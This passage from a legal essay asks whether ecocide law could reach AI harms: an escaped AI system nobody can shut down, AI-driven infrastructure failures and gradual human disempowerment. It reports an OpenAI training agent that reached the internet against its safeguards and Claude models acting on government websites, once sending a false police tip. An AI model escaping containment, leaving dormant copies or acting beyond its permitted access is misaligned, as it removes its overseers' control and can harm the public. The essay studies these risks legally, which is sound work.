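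Several critics think that the Panel missed this opportunity, and they mainly object to the "wanton" test. Winter quotes the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who says that the Panel's text makes knowing destruction a crime only when people lack "a good enough reason" for it. Winter also quotes Christina Voigt, who sat on the Panel and defended the compromise. She wrote that a purely ecocentric definition might have sent a stronger signal but might also have had less chance of adoption.

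Winter then objects to the two phrases on which the inclusive reading depends. He would have left human life out of the examples of "severe" damage, or given no examples at all. He also criticises "a large number of human beings" as a sign of bias, and would have measured "widespread" by geographical extent alone. He overstates part of his case when he writes that the Panel generally treats environmental damage as ecocide only if it harms humans. The definition lists human effects after the word "including", so the ruin of an uninhabited island could qualify, and he concedes elsewhere that parts of nature with no human use could technically be covered. But his changes would remove both phrases, leaving a prosecutor in the pathogen case with only the word "biosphere".

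Gillett reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks that ecocide can join the ICC's other crimes without losing its purpose only if it protects nature whether or not people or their property suffer. None of the acts listed in his definition consists of harming people. He also worries that if the law merged people with nature, human interests would come to dominate in practice, because forests can't speak for themselves as human groups can. In the pathogen case, for example, a court dealing with 300,000 human victims might pay little attention to damage to a wetland.

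Under Gillett's text, neither the original pathogen case nor the hospital attack would qualify. The extinct apes and the radioactive release would have a good chance of qualifying, because his list includes acts such as damaging ecosystems or the habitats of wild animals. For the human victims, he would rely on existing crimes that protect people, and he mentions persecution and "other inhumane acts", both crimes against humanity. Whether those crimes would fit a developer who attacked nobody is a separate question.

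Hamilton rejects the choice between the two camps. In her view, both wrongly assume that people and nature are separate, with interests a judge can trade against each other. Her example is a dam. On the usual view, a court weighs the harm to the river against the benefit of the reservoir to people. But the dam may also destroy the fish that nearby communities eat, and change the carbon cycle in ways that hurt people far away. For indigenous communities, it may silence a river that has long guided them. She wants the definition of ecocide to require courts to weigh the harm to both nature and people against the benefits to people.

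This would make more conduct criminal, because a project with more harm to weigh against its benefits would need greater benefits to avoid being "clearly excessive". Hamilton also expects that judges would have to ask which people gain and which lose. Her main interest, however, is in what a definition of ecocide implies about people and nature, because she doubts that international trials will do much to prevent environmental damage and thinks their one certain benefit is to express condemnation.

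Gillett replies that people need nature to survive but nature does not need people, so it does not follow from our dependence on nature that a judge assessing harm to nature must take human interests into account. He has a point about the logic, but Hamilton's proposal needs only the claim that severe damage to nature nearly always hurts somebody, which is much weaker than the claim that nature depends on people.

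That weaker claim is also why her amendment would not help in the pathogen case. She argues that severe environmental damage always harms people, but the case needs the reverse, that severe harm to people always damages the environment, and she does not argue that. Her amended balance would apply only after the prosecutor had proved damage to the environment. It would help in the radioactive release, because the deaths would certainly be weighed against the benefits the developer expected from the model. In the original pathogen case, the court would never reach that balance. A judge who took her philosophy literally might hold that killing people is harming nature, but Article 22 would be an obstacle, and Hamilton herself predicts that criminal lawyers would refuse to read in what the drafters had left out.

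One of the oldest definitions of ecocide comes closest to covering the pathogen case. In 1973 the American legal scholar Richard Falk drafted a convention that defined ecocide as acts intended to disrupt or destroy "a human ecosystem", in whole or in part. A city suffering a deadly epidemic might well count as a disrupted human ecosystem, although Gillett cites a later complaint that the phrase "human ecosystem" is vague and undefined. Falk's definition might therefore cover the group that made and spread the pathogen, but it would not cover the developer, who may have foreseen the deaths without intending them.

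## Can a loss of control over AI be severe, widespread or long-term?

In the escaped-system case, an AI system runs on servers in 40 countries and nobody can shut it down, but after six months it hasn't killed anyone or damaged a river or forest. The 2021 definition therefore doesn't cover the case, even on the inclusive reading that counts people as part of the environment. A drafter could still use "severe", "widespread" and "long-term" to define a crime meant to protect something other than the environment. Whether a loss of control could meet those thresholds without hurting anyone depends first on what "loss of control" means.

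### What counts as losing control

The best-known definition of loss of control comes from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries. Its 2025 edition described AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording covers a system that people could stop, but only with great difficulty and expense. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the older wording left it unclear whether such a system counted.

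Other definitions are much broader. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, this would include a model that cheats on a test, even though its user can switch it off.

Writers also disagree about whether an AI has to act for people to lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both systems that undermine human control and people who passively cede it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. If a city's traffic software crashes, for instance, the city has lost control of its junctions even though nothing else is directing the cars. The same paper criticises writers because they often don't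 explain what control is or what exactly people lose with it.

The escaped system meets all these definitions, provided that getting it back under control would be at least extremely costly.

### Grades of severity and persistence

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Early writing on AI safety mostly treated it as a single event, with a system either under human control or not.

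Stix and colleagues developed the most detailed scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the economic loss. They graded these by severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

Their lowest grade, "Deviation", covers events that do limited harm and are easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example. They put the line between Deviation and Bounded at a loss of about $1.4 billion, which is a threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events, adjusted for inflation. All 12 scenarios were far above it, with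 the smallest loss at about $30 billion. Eight were Bounded, and the four Strict ones all ended in extinction.

The researchers used the same estimate of economic loss for both severity and persistence, so every scenario scored the same on each, although they acknowledge that the two don't always go together. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises the grades as low severity with low persistence, high severity with low persistence, and high severity with high persistence. The scale has no grade for low severity with high persistence, which has been the escaped system's situation for six months. The system doesn't qualify as a Deviation because it is too hard to stop, or as Bounded because it has done too little harm.

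### Two incidents from 2026

Two real events from the autumn of 2026 are much easier to grade. On 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI was training, which should have worked offline, gained access to the public internet and reached a chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a news agency report, quoted the company admitting that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that the company would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training.

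The other event was a series of incidents at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude, during tests and internal use, took actions it should not have taken on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, a Claude model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

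In both events people failed to direct a model reliably, so the EU wording, read literally, would cover them. Neither comes close to meeting the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the companies could stop the models without extreme cost. Both are Deviations on Apollo's scale, and neither caused the "very serious" harm that "severe" requires.

The two incidents did little damage, but they may still be warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has five warning levels. The first applies when nobody has observed any sign of loss of control, even in research or testing, and the two incidents would probably rule it out. Warning levels track how close the danger may be, whereas the ecocide thresholds measure how bad the damage is, so an event can be high on one scale and low on the other.

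### Forty countries

The escaped system meets the "widespread" threshold most easily, because damage is widespread if it crosses state boundaries and the system is running in 40 states. Harm from AI can easily cross borders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it may occur in countries other than the one where the system was built. Stix and colleagues add that events in a single country could start a strict loss of control that affects every other country.

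The border condition applies to the damage, not to its possible causes. A ship that carries poison through the waters of five states has not damaged any of them unless the poison leaks. The escaped system therefore counts as widespread damage only if people in more than one country have already lost something. If lost control is itself the damage, people in all 40 countries have suffered it, but if it is only a source of later damage, there is no damage to measure yet.

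The border condition is also too easy to meet online, because data crosses borders far faster than an oil spill does. If an American company's model sent its false tip to a police force in Canada, the harm would cross a border even though it was small. A drafter adapting the thresholds to AI would do better to drop the condition and rely on the number of people affected, or to require serious effects in several countries.

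### What would recovery mean?

If regaining control of the escaped system is impossible, the loss is irreversible and therefore long-term. But the 2026 definition also covers cases where control can be regained at extreme cost. That kind of loss is reversible, so it would be long-term only if "natural recovery" could not put it right within a reasonable time.

An AI system might stop by itself if its hardware failed or somebody stopped paying for the servers, but a judge could not rely on any process like a forest's regrowth. Reading "natural recovery" literally would also have absurd results. A payment system that engineers repaired in an hour would have suffered long-term damage, since it would never have recovered without them. Judges would presumably avoid this by deciding that the phrase does not apply to computers. That would leave only irreversibility, and a system that people could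 stop only at ruinous cost would not meet the threshold.

A drafter who wanted to include such a system would have to replace natural recovery with recovery through human effort, and define when that recovery is complete. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates three steps. Containment stops the system from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or power. Neutralisation removes the threat before anyone lifts the containment, because a system that resists control might leave dormant copies and start again. Recovery then repairs the damage from the incident and the response to it.

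Suppose that governments cut the escaped system off from the networks in the seventh month, engineers report in the ninth that they have found and deleted every copy, and they finish replacing the affected servers in the twentieth. If a reasonable period is one year, the loss of control was long-term only if it lasted until the servers were replaced. It seems best to say that it ended in the ninth month. In the seventh, the danger would have returned as soon as the networks reopened, while by the ninth people could correct and stop everything they knew of, though they still had a lot to rebuild.

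The starting date can be just as hard to determine. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to say when control was lost. If the system had copied itself to other servers a year before anyone noticed, the one-year period would already be over when the copies were discovered.

Apollo's measure of persistence can't replace "long-term" because it covers only interrupting harm, not repairing it. Apollo compares this to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. If a tanker's crew plugged a leak within a day, the spill would have low persistence even if the coast took six years to recover. The escaped system would have high persistence because nobody can stop it, even though there is nothing yet to repair.

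Someone also has to decide when recovery is complete. Ecologists can compare an oiled coast with earlier spills, but nobody has a record of recoveries from an escaped AI system. The people who know most about the system probably work for its developer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how much developers know that outsiders don't. According to IANS, OpenAI planned to resume after the September incident once it had confirmed the fix itself and done more security testing. That may be enough for an 11-day pause, but a criminal court could hardly let the defendant's employer certify that the damage was over.

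A contributor to the ICC Forum objects that the Panel's thresholds have no objective boundary. A new test of recovery would be open to the same objection, and it would not even have ecosystem science to support it. Gruetzemacher thinks the quality of a recovery should depend on its speed, on whether humanity keeps its "strategic optionality" (the range of choices still open to it), and on whether governments keep functioning. These are sensible policy aims, but a judge would find them vague. One country might accept a contained AI system that its neighbour wanted destroyed. A statute could avoid some of the argument with a fixed rule, for example that control has returned once independent inspectors have found no running copy of the system for a year.

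### Is lost control itself the damage?

"Severe" is the hardest threshold, because the escaped system has not hurt anyone. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, treats the loss of control itself as a psychological harm that people need to prevent "regardless of other consequences". This is a weak basis for a crime, because a farmer who has never heard of the escape suffers no psychological harm from it, and a false rumour of an escape could cause as much distress as a real one.

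Stix and colleagues take the other view, at least for their scale. They grade a scenario by the bad outcome that follows the loss of control, such as a blackout, a pandemic or a war. On this view the escaped system is only a source of possible damage.

If a drafter removed the reference to the environment, the Panel's definition of "severe" could be read to include or exclude a loss of control over AI. Losing the power to stop a dangerous system is certainly an "adverse" change, and damage can be severe without any deaths. But a court would still have to decide whether the change was "very serious" if people's daily lives had stayed the same.

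The cost of regaining control may help show whether a loss of control is severe. If a thief copies the keys to every flat in a building, the tenants can no longer decide who comes in and have to pay for new locks, even if he hasn't entered any of the flats. Similarly, if the escaped system were on 4,000 rented servers that the owners could wipe for $500 each, removing it would cost $2 million. That would be a nuisance, and hardly a loss of control on the 2026 definition. If it were on 3 million machines that had to be replaced at $1,000 each, the cost would be $3 billion, more than twice Apollo's threshold for a national-level event, before counting disruption. A court could reasonably call that a grave impact on economic resources.

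This measure has its own problems. No money is spent until someone decides to act, so a court would have to count an expense that might never arise. A careful response can also cost more than the incident itself, as the 11-day pause at OpenAI may well have done, and the law shouldn't make a company look guiltier for being cautious. Counting only the cost of the cheapest reliable way to regain control would solve this second problem.

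The response to an escape could also do the worst harm. The strongest measures that Gruetzemacher considers include shutting down critical infrastructure, which could cut off power to life-support equipment. If patients died because a government had to switch off the grid to stop the escaped system, a court might well treat their deaths as a consequence of the escape. The damage would then clearly be severe, even though the system itself had never harmed anyone.

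### The comparison with aggression

International criminal law already treats one kind of loss of control as a grave harm even when few people die. Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute defines the crime of aggression as involving armed force against the "sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence" of a state. The acts it lists include blockading a port and occupying territory after an invasion, however briefly, and none of them has to kill anyone. When Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940, the Danish government gave in within hours, after very little fighting, and the Danes lost control of their country. The Nuremberg tribunal still held that the invasion was an act of aggressive war.

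If self-government is worth protecting against a foreign army, it is arguably worth protecting against an AI system that takes it away. But the Danes lost control over their country in 1940, while in the case of the escaped system people may have lost control over only one computer program. Whether that loss resembles an occupation depends on how much the system can interfere with the means by which people govern themselves.

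The severity of a loss of control over AI depends on what the system does. If it sits idle on rented servers, every government still governs, and the loss isn't severe. If it has got into ports and power grids and refuses the operators' instructions, people can no longer make decisions that used to be theirs, and the loss is comparable to an occupation even if the power stays on.

Severity is harder to judge when an AI system has got into the grids and ports but leaves the operators alone. They can run everything as usual, but only as long as the system doesn't interfere. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, would say that these people have lost their freedom, like a servant with a kind master, because someone else could interfere at will. Similarly, a foreign army that stays in its barracks and gives no orders is still an occupying army. But a program that can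 interfere may have no tendency to do so, whereas foreign soldiers are there because a government sent them. It seems reasonable to call this loss severe if nobody can remove the system, but a judge could disagree in good faith.

Aggression also has a threshold. The act must be a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale, and the ICC's member states agreed in 2010 that no one of these is enough alone. A patrol that strays over a border for an hour breaches sovereignty but does not commit a crime under the Statute. A crime of losing control over AI would need a similar threshold, or it would cover incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

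If the system is idle, a prosecutor would have to rely on the danger of later harm. The Panel's text allows that in principle, but the prosecutor would have to prove that there was a substantial likelihood of severe damage.

### Bostrom's grid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom ranks harms differently in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), by scope and severity. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational (affecting many generations) and pan-generational (affecting almost all of them). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing.

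The words in the three schemes overlap, but they don't divide up harm in the same way:

| What is being measured | 2021 definition | Bostrom | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How badly people or things suffer | Severe | Severity | Severity |
| How many people or how large an area | Widespread | Scope | Severity |
| How long it lasts | Long-term | Scope | Persistence, in part |

Bostrom puts space and time on one scale, which suits harm to humanity as a whole but has no obvious place for damage that is both local and permanent. The Panel's text can cover such damage, such as a lagoon permanently losing its mangroves. The Panel also set a much lower threshold, since its poisoned city would be only local on Bostrom's scale. A crime that required an existential catastrophe would not cover the 300,000 deaths in the pathogen case.

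For the escaped system, the most important difference is that Bostrom counts lost potential. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. This includes futures in which everyone survives but people can never again decide what happens to them. Gruetzemacher likewise notes that if people can never regain control, the result may be lasting marginalisation rather than extinction. Stix and colleagues set their upper boundary at nearly the same point, where humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense". But all their examples above that boundary are extinctions, and they left gradual human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain.

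On Bostrom's grid, the escaped system is roughly global in scope and imperceptible in severity after six months, but in fifty years it might be an existential catastrophe without having killed anyone. The Panel's word "severe" fits that kind of loss poorly, because it refers to changes, disruption or harm to things that exist, and a court would have to compare the actual future with one that never happened. "Irreversible" fits better. When poachers kill the last rhinos of a species, the damage is so bad partly because there will never be another, and the Panel's definition lets a court consider this without estimating how many would have been born.

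## Can disruption of economies and institutions meet the thresholds?

The infrastructure failure, in which faulty AI agents cut off power and payments in three countries, kills 400 people and costs $60 billion. The cost alone would meet the thresholds in the 2021 definition, even though everything is working again within three months, because a grave economic loss that crosses borders is both severe and widespread.

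The case still isn't ecocide, because power grids and payment systems are not part of the environment as the Panel defined it. A long blackout might also harm nature. If a city's sewage works lost power, raw sewage would run into the river, and a prosecutor could argue that this was very serious harm to the hydrosphere. On the narrow reading, she could count the people who fell ill from the water and the downstream fishery's losses, but not the patients whose ventilators stopped or the businesses that failed because nobody could pay them. Those uncounted losses make up most of the harm.

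### What is left without the environment

A drafter could cover the infrastructure failure by deleting the words "to the environment", but those words also exclude most disasters of ordinary economic and political life.

Suppose the directors of a large bank lend recklessly against overpriced flats and hide the losses from the regulator, knowing that the bank will probably collapse. It does, and it brings down banks in two neighbouring countries. The crisis costs $200 billion, and 900,000 people lose their jobs. The impact on economic resources is grave, the damage crosses borders, and hiding the losses was unlawful. If the definition of ecocide no longer required damage to the environment, the directors would have committed an international crime that ranks beside genocide.

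The directors probably deserve punishment, but national law can provide it. In Britain, a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years if she knew of the risk and her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of her. That offence requires the bank to have failed, whereas under the shortened ecocide text the directors would be guilty even if a rescue had saved the bank.

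A failed vaccine programme is a harder case. An aid agency vaccinates 6 million children against measles in four countries. Its managers know that many of their refrigerated lorries break down and that warm doses don't work, but also that waiting a year would leave every child unprotected. A third of the doses spoil. Clinics record those 2 million children as protected, so nobody offers them another dose, and 8,000 die in the next outbreak. The harm is severe, widespread and, because death is irreversible, long-term. Returning to the law of war's stricter test, which requires all three, would not exclude this case.

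The managers' defence would rest on the second threshold. Their conduct was not "wanton" if the expected loss was not clearly excessive compared with the benefit of protecting 4 million children. But if they broke the law by running the lorries without a safety certificate, that benefit would no longer be a defence. The Stop Ecocide Foundation commentary explains that "unlawful" was meant to capture environmentally harmful acts that the law already prohibits. If the definition no longer refers to the environment, it isn't clear which laws would count.

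Raising the thresholds would not help, because any higher figure would exclude the AI case first. The vaccine programme kills twenty times as many people as the infrastructure failure, and the banking crisis costs more than three times as much. The problem is that the thresholds depend only on the size of the harm. The Rome Statute's existing crimes also require a particular kind of wrong, such as an attack on civilians, and ecocide requires damage to the environment. AI laws with thresholds based on deaths or costs avoid this problem because they apply only to AI.

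### Who caused the November outages?

The infrastructure failure is also simpler than real events because its cause is assumed. In November 2026, failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency within about a week disrupted email and banking and grounded flights for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) also described the outages as probably unconnected, although the weaknesses they exposed might not be.

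A prosecutor might reach the thresholds by adding these failures together. But if they had separate causes, she would have to charge each one separately, and most would be too small.

AI may still have played an indirect part. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, AI tools keep finding new security flaws, and the rush to patch them before hackers use them can itself cause failures. Suppose an AI tool finds a flaw in an airport's software, engineers rush out a patch, and the patch crashes the system. The usual legal test of cause is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Without the AI tool, nobody would have written the patch that week. Without the original programmer's mistake, there would have been nothing to patch, and without the hurry, the engineers might have tested the patch properly. All three pass the test, so a court would have to decide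 which of them it is fair to blame, and few people would choose the company whose tool found the flaw.

Ecocide is an endangerment offence, so the prosecutor does not have to show that the accused caused an actual outage, which removes part of this difficulty. But the prosecutor must still show that the accused knew damage was substantially likely to be "caused by those acts". It will be hard to prove that somebody foresaw a failure if investigators can't trace it to its source even afterwards.

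### Losing influence slowly

The outages involved specific failures that could be investigated. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how AI could cause enormous harm without any such failure. They argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, with no AI takeover and no single disaster.

The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it. If AI did most of the work, staffed the offices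 and police forces, and produced most of what people read and watched, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people.

Competition would drive the change. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did so would fear falling behind its neighbours. Attempts to repair one system could also weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would be fed, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

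Kulveit and colleagues support this with "rentier states", countries that live off oil or similar income. Such states need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. This evidence gives the argument limited support. Norway has vast oil revenues and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found oil. Pensioners earn no wages, yet politicians in many countries court them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people still run the state and do most of the work in all these places, so nobody has seen what happens when they don't.

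Krueger (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, thinks humanity could lose all power, either quickly through a "rogue AI" or gradually, and that this could be more likely than not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

If the scenario came true, it would be widespread by any measure and, if people could never recover their influence, long-term too. Its severity would depend on how far it went. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but matter less and less to how the economy runs, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food. The absolute form is clearly severe, but a criminal court would still find it hard to establish who had done what, and when.

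### An act, a harm and a date

Suppose 30,000 companies in a country each replace half their office staff with AI over twelve years. The tax authority hands its audits to AI, and the courts let AI draft their rulings. By the end, few citizens pay income tax, and ministers sign whatever the software recommends because nobody in their ministries can check it. Each of these decisions may have been lawful and sensible at the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that individually reasonable decisions can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course.

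A prosecutor might look for the wrongful act earlier, in the release of the AI models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and the work of many actors, explains why this is difficult. The danger comes from AI being good at many tasks, which is largely what people want, so most of the risk has to be managed later, as society adopts the technology. Releasing a useful model would rarely be "wanton", because its benefits are large and immediate and the harm depends on what thousands of other people do with it.

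The harm of relative disempowerment is also more open to dispute than that of an oil spill, because crime might fall, public services might improve and the economy might grow. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a culture made mostly by AI for people is not obviously bad in itself. They compare it with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them. Some citizens would see such a future as a catastrophe and others would welcome it, and an international crime needs more agreement than that about what the wrong is.

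The loss of human influence also doesn't happen on a particular day. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money it spends without supervision. These figures would show a trend, but not the point at which people had lost their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts the line where people have lost their influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. That definition of the catastrophe seems right, but a court could never apply it after the fact, because if human judges could still try and imprison those responsible, people would still have a means of challenging the system and the loss would not be complete.

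A law against creating the danger would avoid this paradox, but the ICC cannot try anyone for conduct before the crime came into force. If a ban took effect in year eight of the twelve, prosecutors would have to show what the last four years of automation had added to the danger.

### The comparison with greenhouse gases

Ecocide scholars face the same problem with climate change. Keenan (2019), in *International Criminal Law and Climate Change*, notes that its causes and effects are spread over space and time and involve many kinds of people, and that working out who is responsible for what "may prove to be an insurmountable task". Rethinking SLIC's *Who could be held responsible for ecocide under the Rome Statute*, a blog post by lawyers, lists among those involved drivers in traffic jams, households with gas heating and anyone who switches on a lamp that runs on coal power.

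The Panel left the question open. Undark's *Legal Experts Settle on Definition for 'Ecocide'* (2021) reports that its co-chair, Philippe Sands, said he was "loath to mention any particular examples" when asked about climate change. He later suggested that a state might commit ecocide by authorising the mining and burning of coal without properly considering the climate. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replied that the definition probably would not cover this.

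Civil courts have gone further. *Constructing the causal chain* (Walker-Crawford, Petkov and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 80 lawsuits since 2015 that seek compensation from large emitters. None has yet won on both the facts and the law. The most encouraging case for claimants is that of Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who sued the German energy company RWE over the risk that a glacial lake would flood his home. In May 2025 a German court rejected his claim on the facts but accepted that a single emitter could, in principle, be liable for its contribution.

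The "but for" test is a large part of the difficulty. Suppose four factories each put 40 units of poison into a river, and 100 units are enough to kill the fish. Each factory can truthfully say that the fish would have died without its poison, since the other three released 120 units. One alternative Walker-Crawford and colleagues describe is the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Any three factories release enough poison to kill the fish, but would not if one were removed, so each factory is a cause.

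The NESS test works well for four factories, but in the country with 30,000 automating companies it would probably count every one of them as a cause of the outcome, along with many of their customers. A prosecutor would then have to choose whom to charge, and Hamilton already fears that prosecutors will use ecocide against marginalised people.

Civil law can also divide responsibility. In a case about a harmful drug, a Californian court allowed damages to be divided by market share, so that a manufacturer with 8% of sales would pay 8% of the compensation. A criminal court can't convict someone of a share of a crime. It must also be sure beyond reasonable doubt, whereas an English or American civil court needs only to find a claim more likely true than false.

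AI presents an even harder problem than the climate in one respect, because nobody has a unit for the influence that people hand over to machines. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, and researchers have traced historical emissions to individual fuel and cement producers. Letting AI plan a supermarket's deliveries and letting it choose a country's military targets are both delegated decisions, but adding them together would make no sense. However, only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a prosecutor could at least identify them.

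Keenan more modestly suggests that prosecutors could weigh the climate damage done by conduct that is already a crime. He compares this with hate-crime laws, which treat a criminal act as more serious because of its motive. A similar rule for AI might punish an official more heavily for bribery if the contract she sold took a public service out of human control. This would cover very little of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a court would not have to find a single cause for all of it.

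### What "cumulative acts" can reach

The Panel's definition covers cumulative acts, but the Panel does not say in its commentary whether one person must commit them all. The definition requires that the acts be committed "with knowledge" of the likely damage, which most naturally means that the person who commits them has that knowledge. On this reading, a court can add up ten years of one director's neglect but cannot combine it with a stranger's.

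The Rome Statute links different people's acts through its general rules on joint responsibility. Someone who makes an essential contribution to a crime under a common plan can be guilty of the whole crime. Someone who knowingly contributes in any other way to a group that shares a criminal purpose can also be held responsible. Rethinking SLIC raises the concern that this last rule could cover the engineers, suppliers and miners at a coal mine. But the rule applies only to groups with a shared purpose, and the 30,000 companies are rivals without one. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the process needs no deliberate scheme.

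Cumulative acts would matter more if one organisation did most of the damage. Suppose that over nine years a ministry moves its benefits, policing and border control to a single AI system. It dismisses the staff who could run them by hand, destroys the old procedures and ignores three written warnings that it will soon be unable to switch the system off. No single step is dramatic, but the same few people take all of them and know what they will lead to. If the crime protected people's control over their own government, a prosecutor would have a case against these people that she could never bring over damage spread across the whole economy.

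States may be easier than individuals to hold responsible for the wider process. In *Causation Puzzles in International Climate Litigation*, Nollkaemper (2023) concludes from recent decisions by international and national courts that a state can be found responsible despite the many causes of climate change. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 2025, saying that the link between a state's conduct and climate harm is looser than in local pollution but that judges can still establish it case by case. A state might similarly owe a duty to keep its essential services under human control. The ICC could not enforce that duty because it tries only individuals.

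## Could a substantial likelihood of AI catastrophe be proved before it happened?

If an AI catastrophe killed a billion people or permanently ended human control over AI, there might be no court left to try anyone for it, so a criminal law against such an event would have to apply before it happened. The 2021 definition of ecocide can apply that early because it describes an endangerment offence, which does not require the damage to occur. But a prosecutor has to prove that there was a "substantial likelihood" of the damage and that the accused knew it. In an oil spill case, she can point to earlier spills as evidence, but no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened.

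Suppose a drafter has removed the reference to the environment, so that deaths from any cause can meet the harm thresholds. We can then consider likelihood without deciding what counts as environmental damage.

### Is it new to punish danger?

In its commentary for the Stop Ecocide Foundation, the Panel wrote that guilt for ecocide comes from creating a dangerous situation and not from a particular outcome, and it listed crimes that it thought already worked this way. Its main example was the Rome Statute's environmental war crime, which a commander commits by launching an attack knowing that it will do excessive damage to nature. It added the war crimes of attacking civilians, civilian buildings, and aid workers or peacekeepers. It also cited genocide, because a killer can be guilty of genocide even if the group survives.

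Four years earlier, McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, wrote that international criminal law had "no precedent for crimes of endangerment". McKinnon, a political theorist, was proposing the crime of postericide, which is conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. She found endangerment crimes only in national law, such as those against drunk driving and selling hazardous products.

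Both claims are partly right. A general who orders the bombing of a chemical plant, knowing that it will poison a river for decades, commits the environmental war crime even if every bomb fails to explode. McKinnon's claim leaves out this case. But the general must know that the attack would cause the damage, so he is more like a gunman who misses than a drunk driver who gets home safely. None of the war crimes on the Panel's list applies to a commander who only risks causing damage. The Panel also cited the First Additional Protocol, which bans methods of warfare that "may be expected" to cause such damage. That wording covers risk, but the Protocol doesn't include the ban in its list of grave breaches, the violations that states must prosecute.

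Genocide is the weakest of the Panel's examples. Gillett calls the analogy "misplaced" because genocide requires an act such as killing or seriously injuring members of a group, so some harm has always happened, and because the perpetrator must also intend to destroy the group.

The Rome Statute contains a better precedent, which the Panel did not cite: the war crime of subjecting captives to medical experiments that kill them or "seriously endanger" their health. A doctor who injects a prisoner with an untested drug can be guilty even if the prisoner recovers. But even then, the doctor has wronged a particular person by experimenting on him. If ecocide became a crime under the Statute, the ICC could for the first time punish someone mainly for exposing the public to a risk.

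Gillett's definition of ecocide requires actual damage. He thinks it strange to call someone who has harmed nothing an "écocidaire", and he expects prosecutors to infer intent more easily from real harm. If an attack on nature failed, prosecutors could charge an attempt, for example against someone the police stopped from poisoning a lake. But the Statute's rule on attempts covers people whose plans fail, so it would not apply to an AI developer who never planned the harm and hoped that nothing would go wrong. Requiring actual damage is also much worse for a disaster that could kill the judges than for a poisoned lake.

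### Near certainty and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the default mens rea for the ICC's crimes. Someone intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Panel reported that most decisions and commentators take this to mean awareness of near certainty. A developer who wants nobody to die but thinks his model has a 40 per cent chance of killing a billion people falls well short of that standard.

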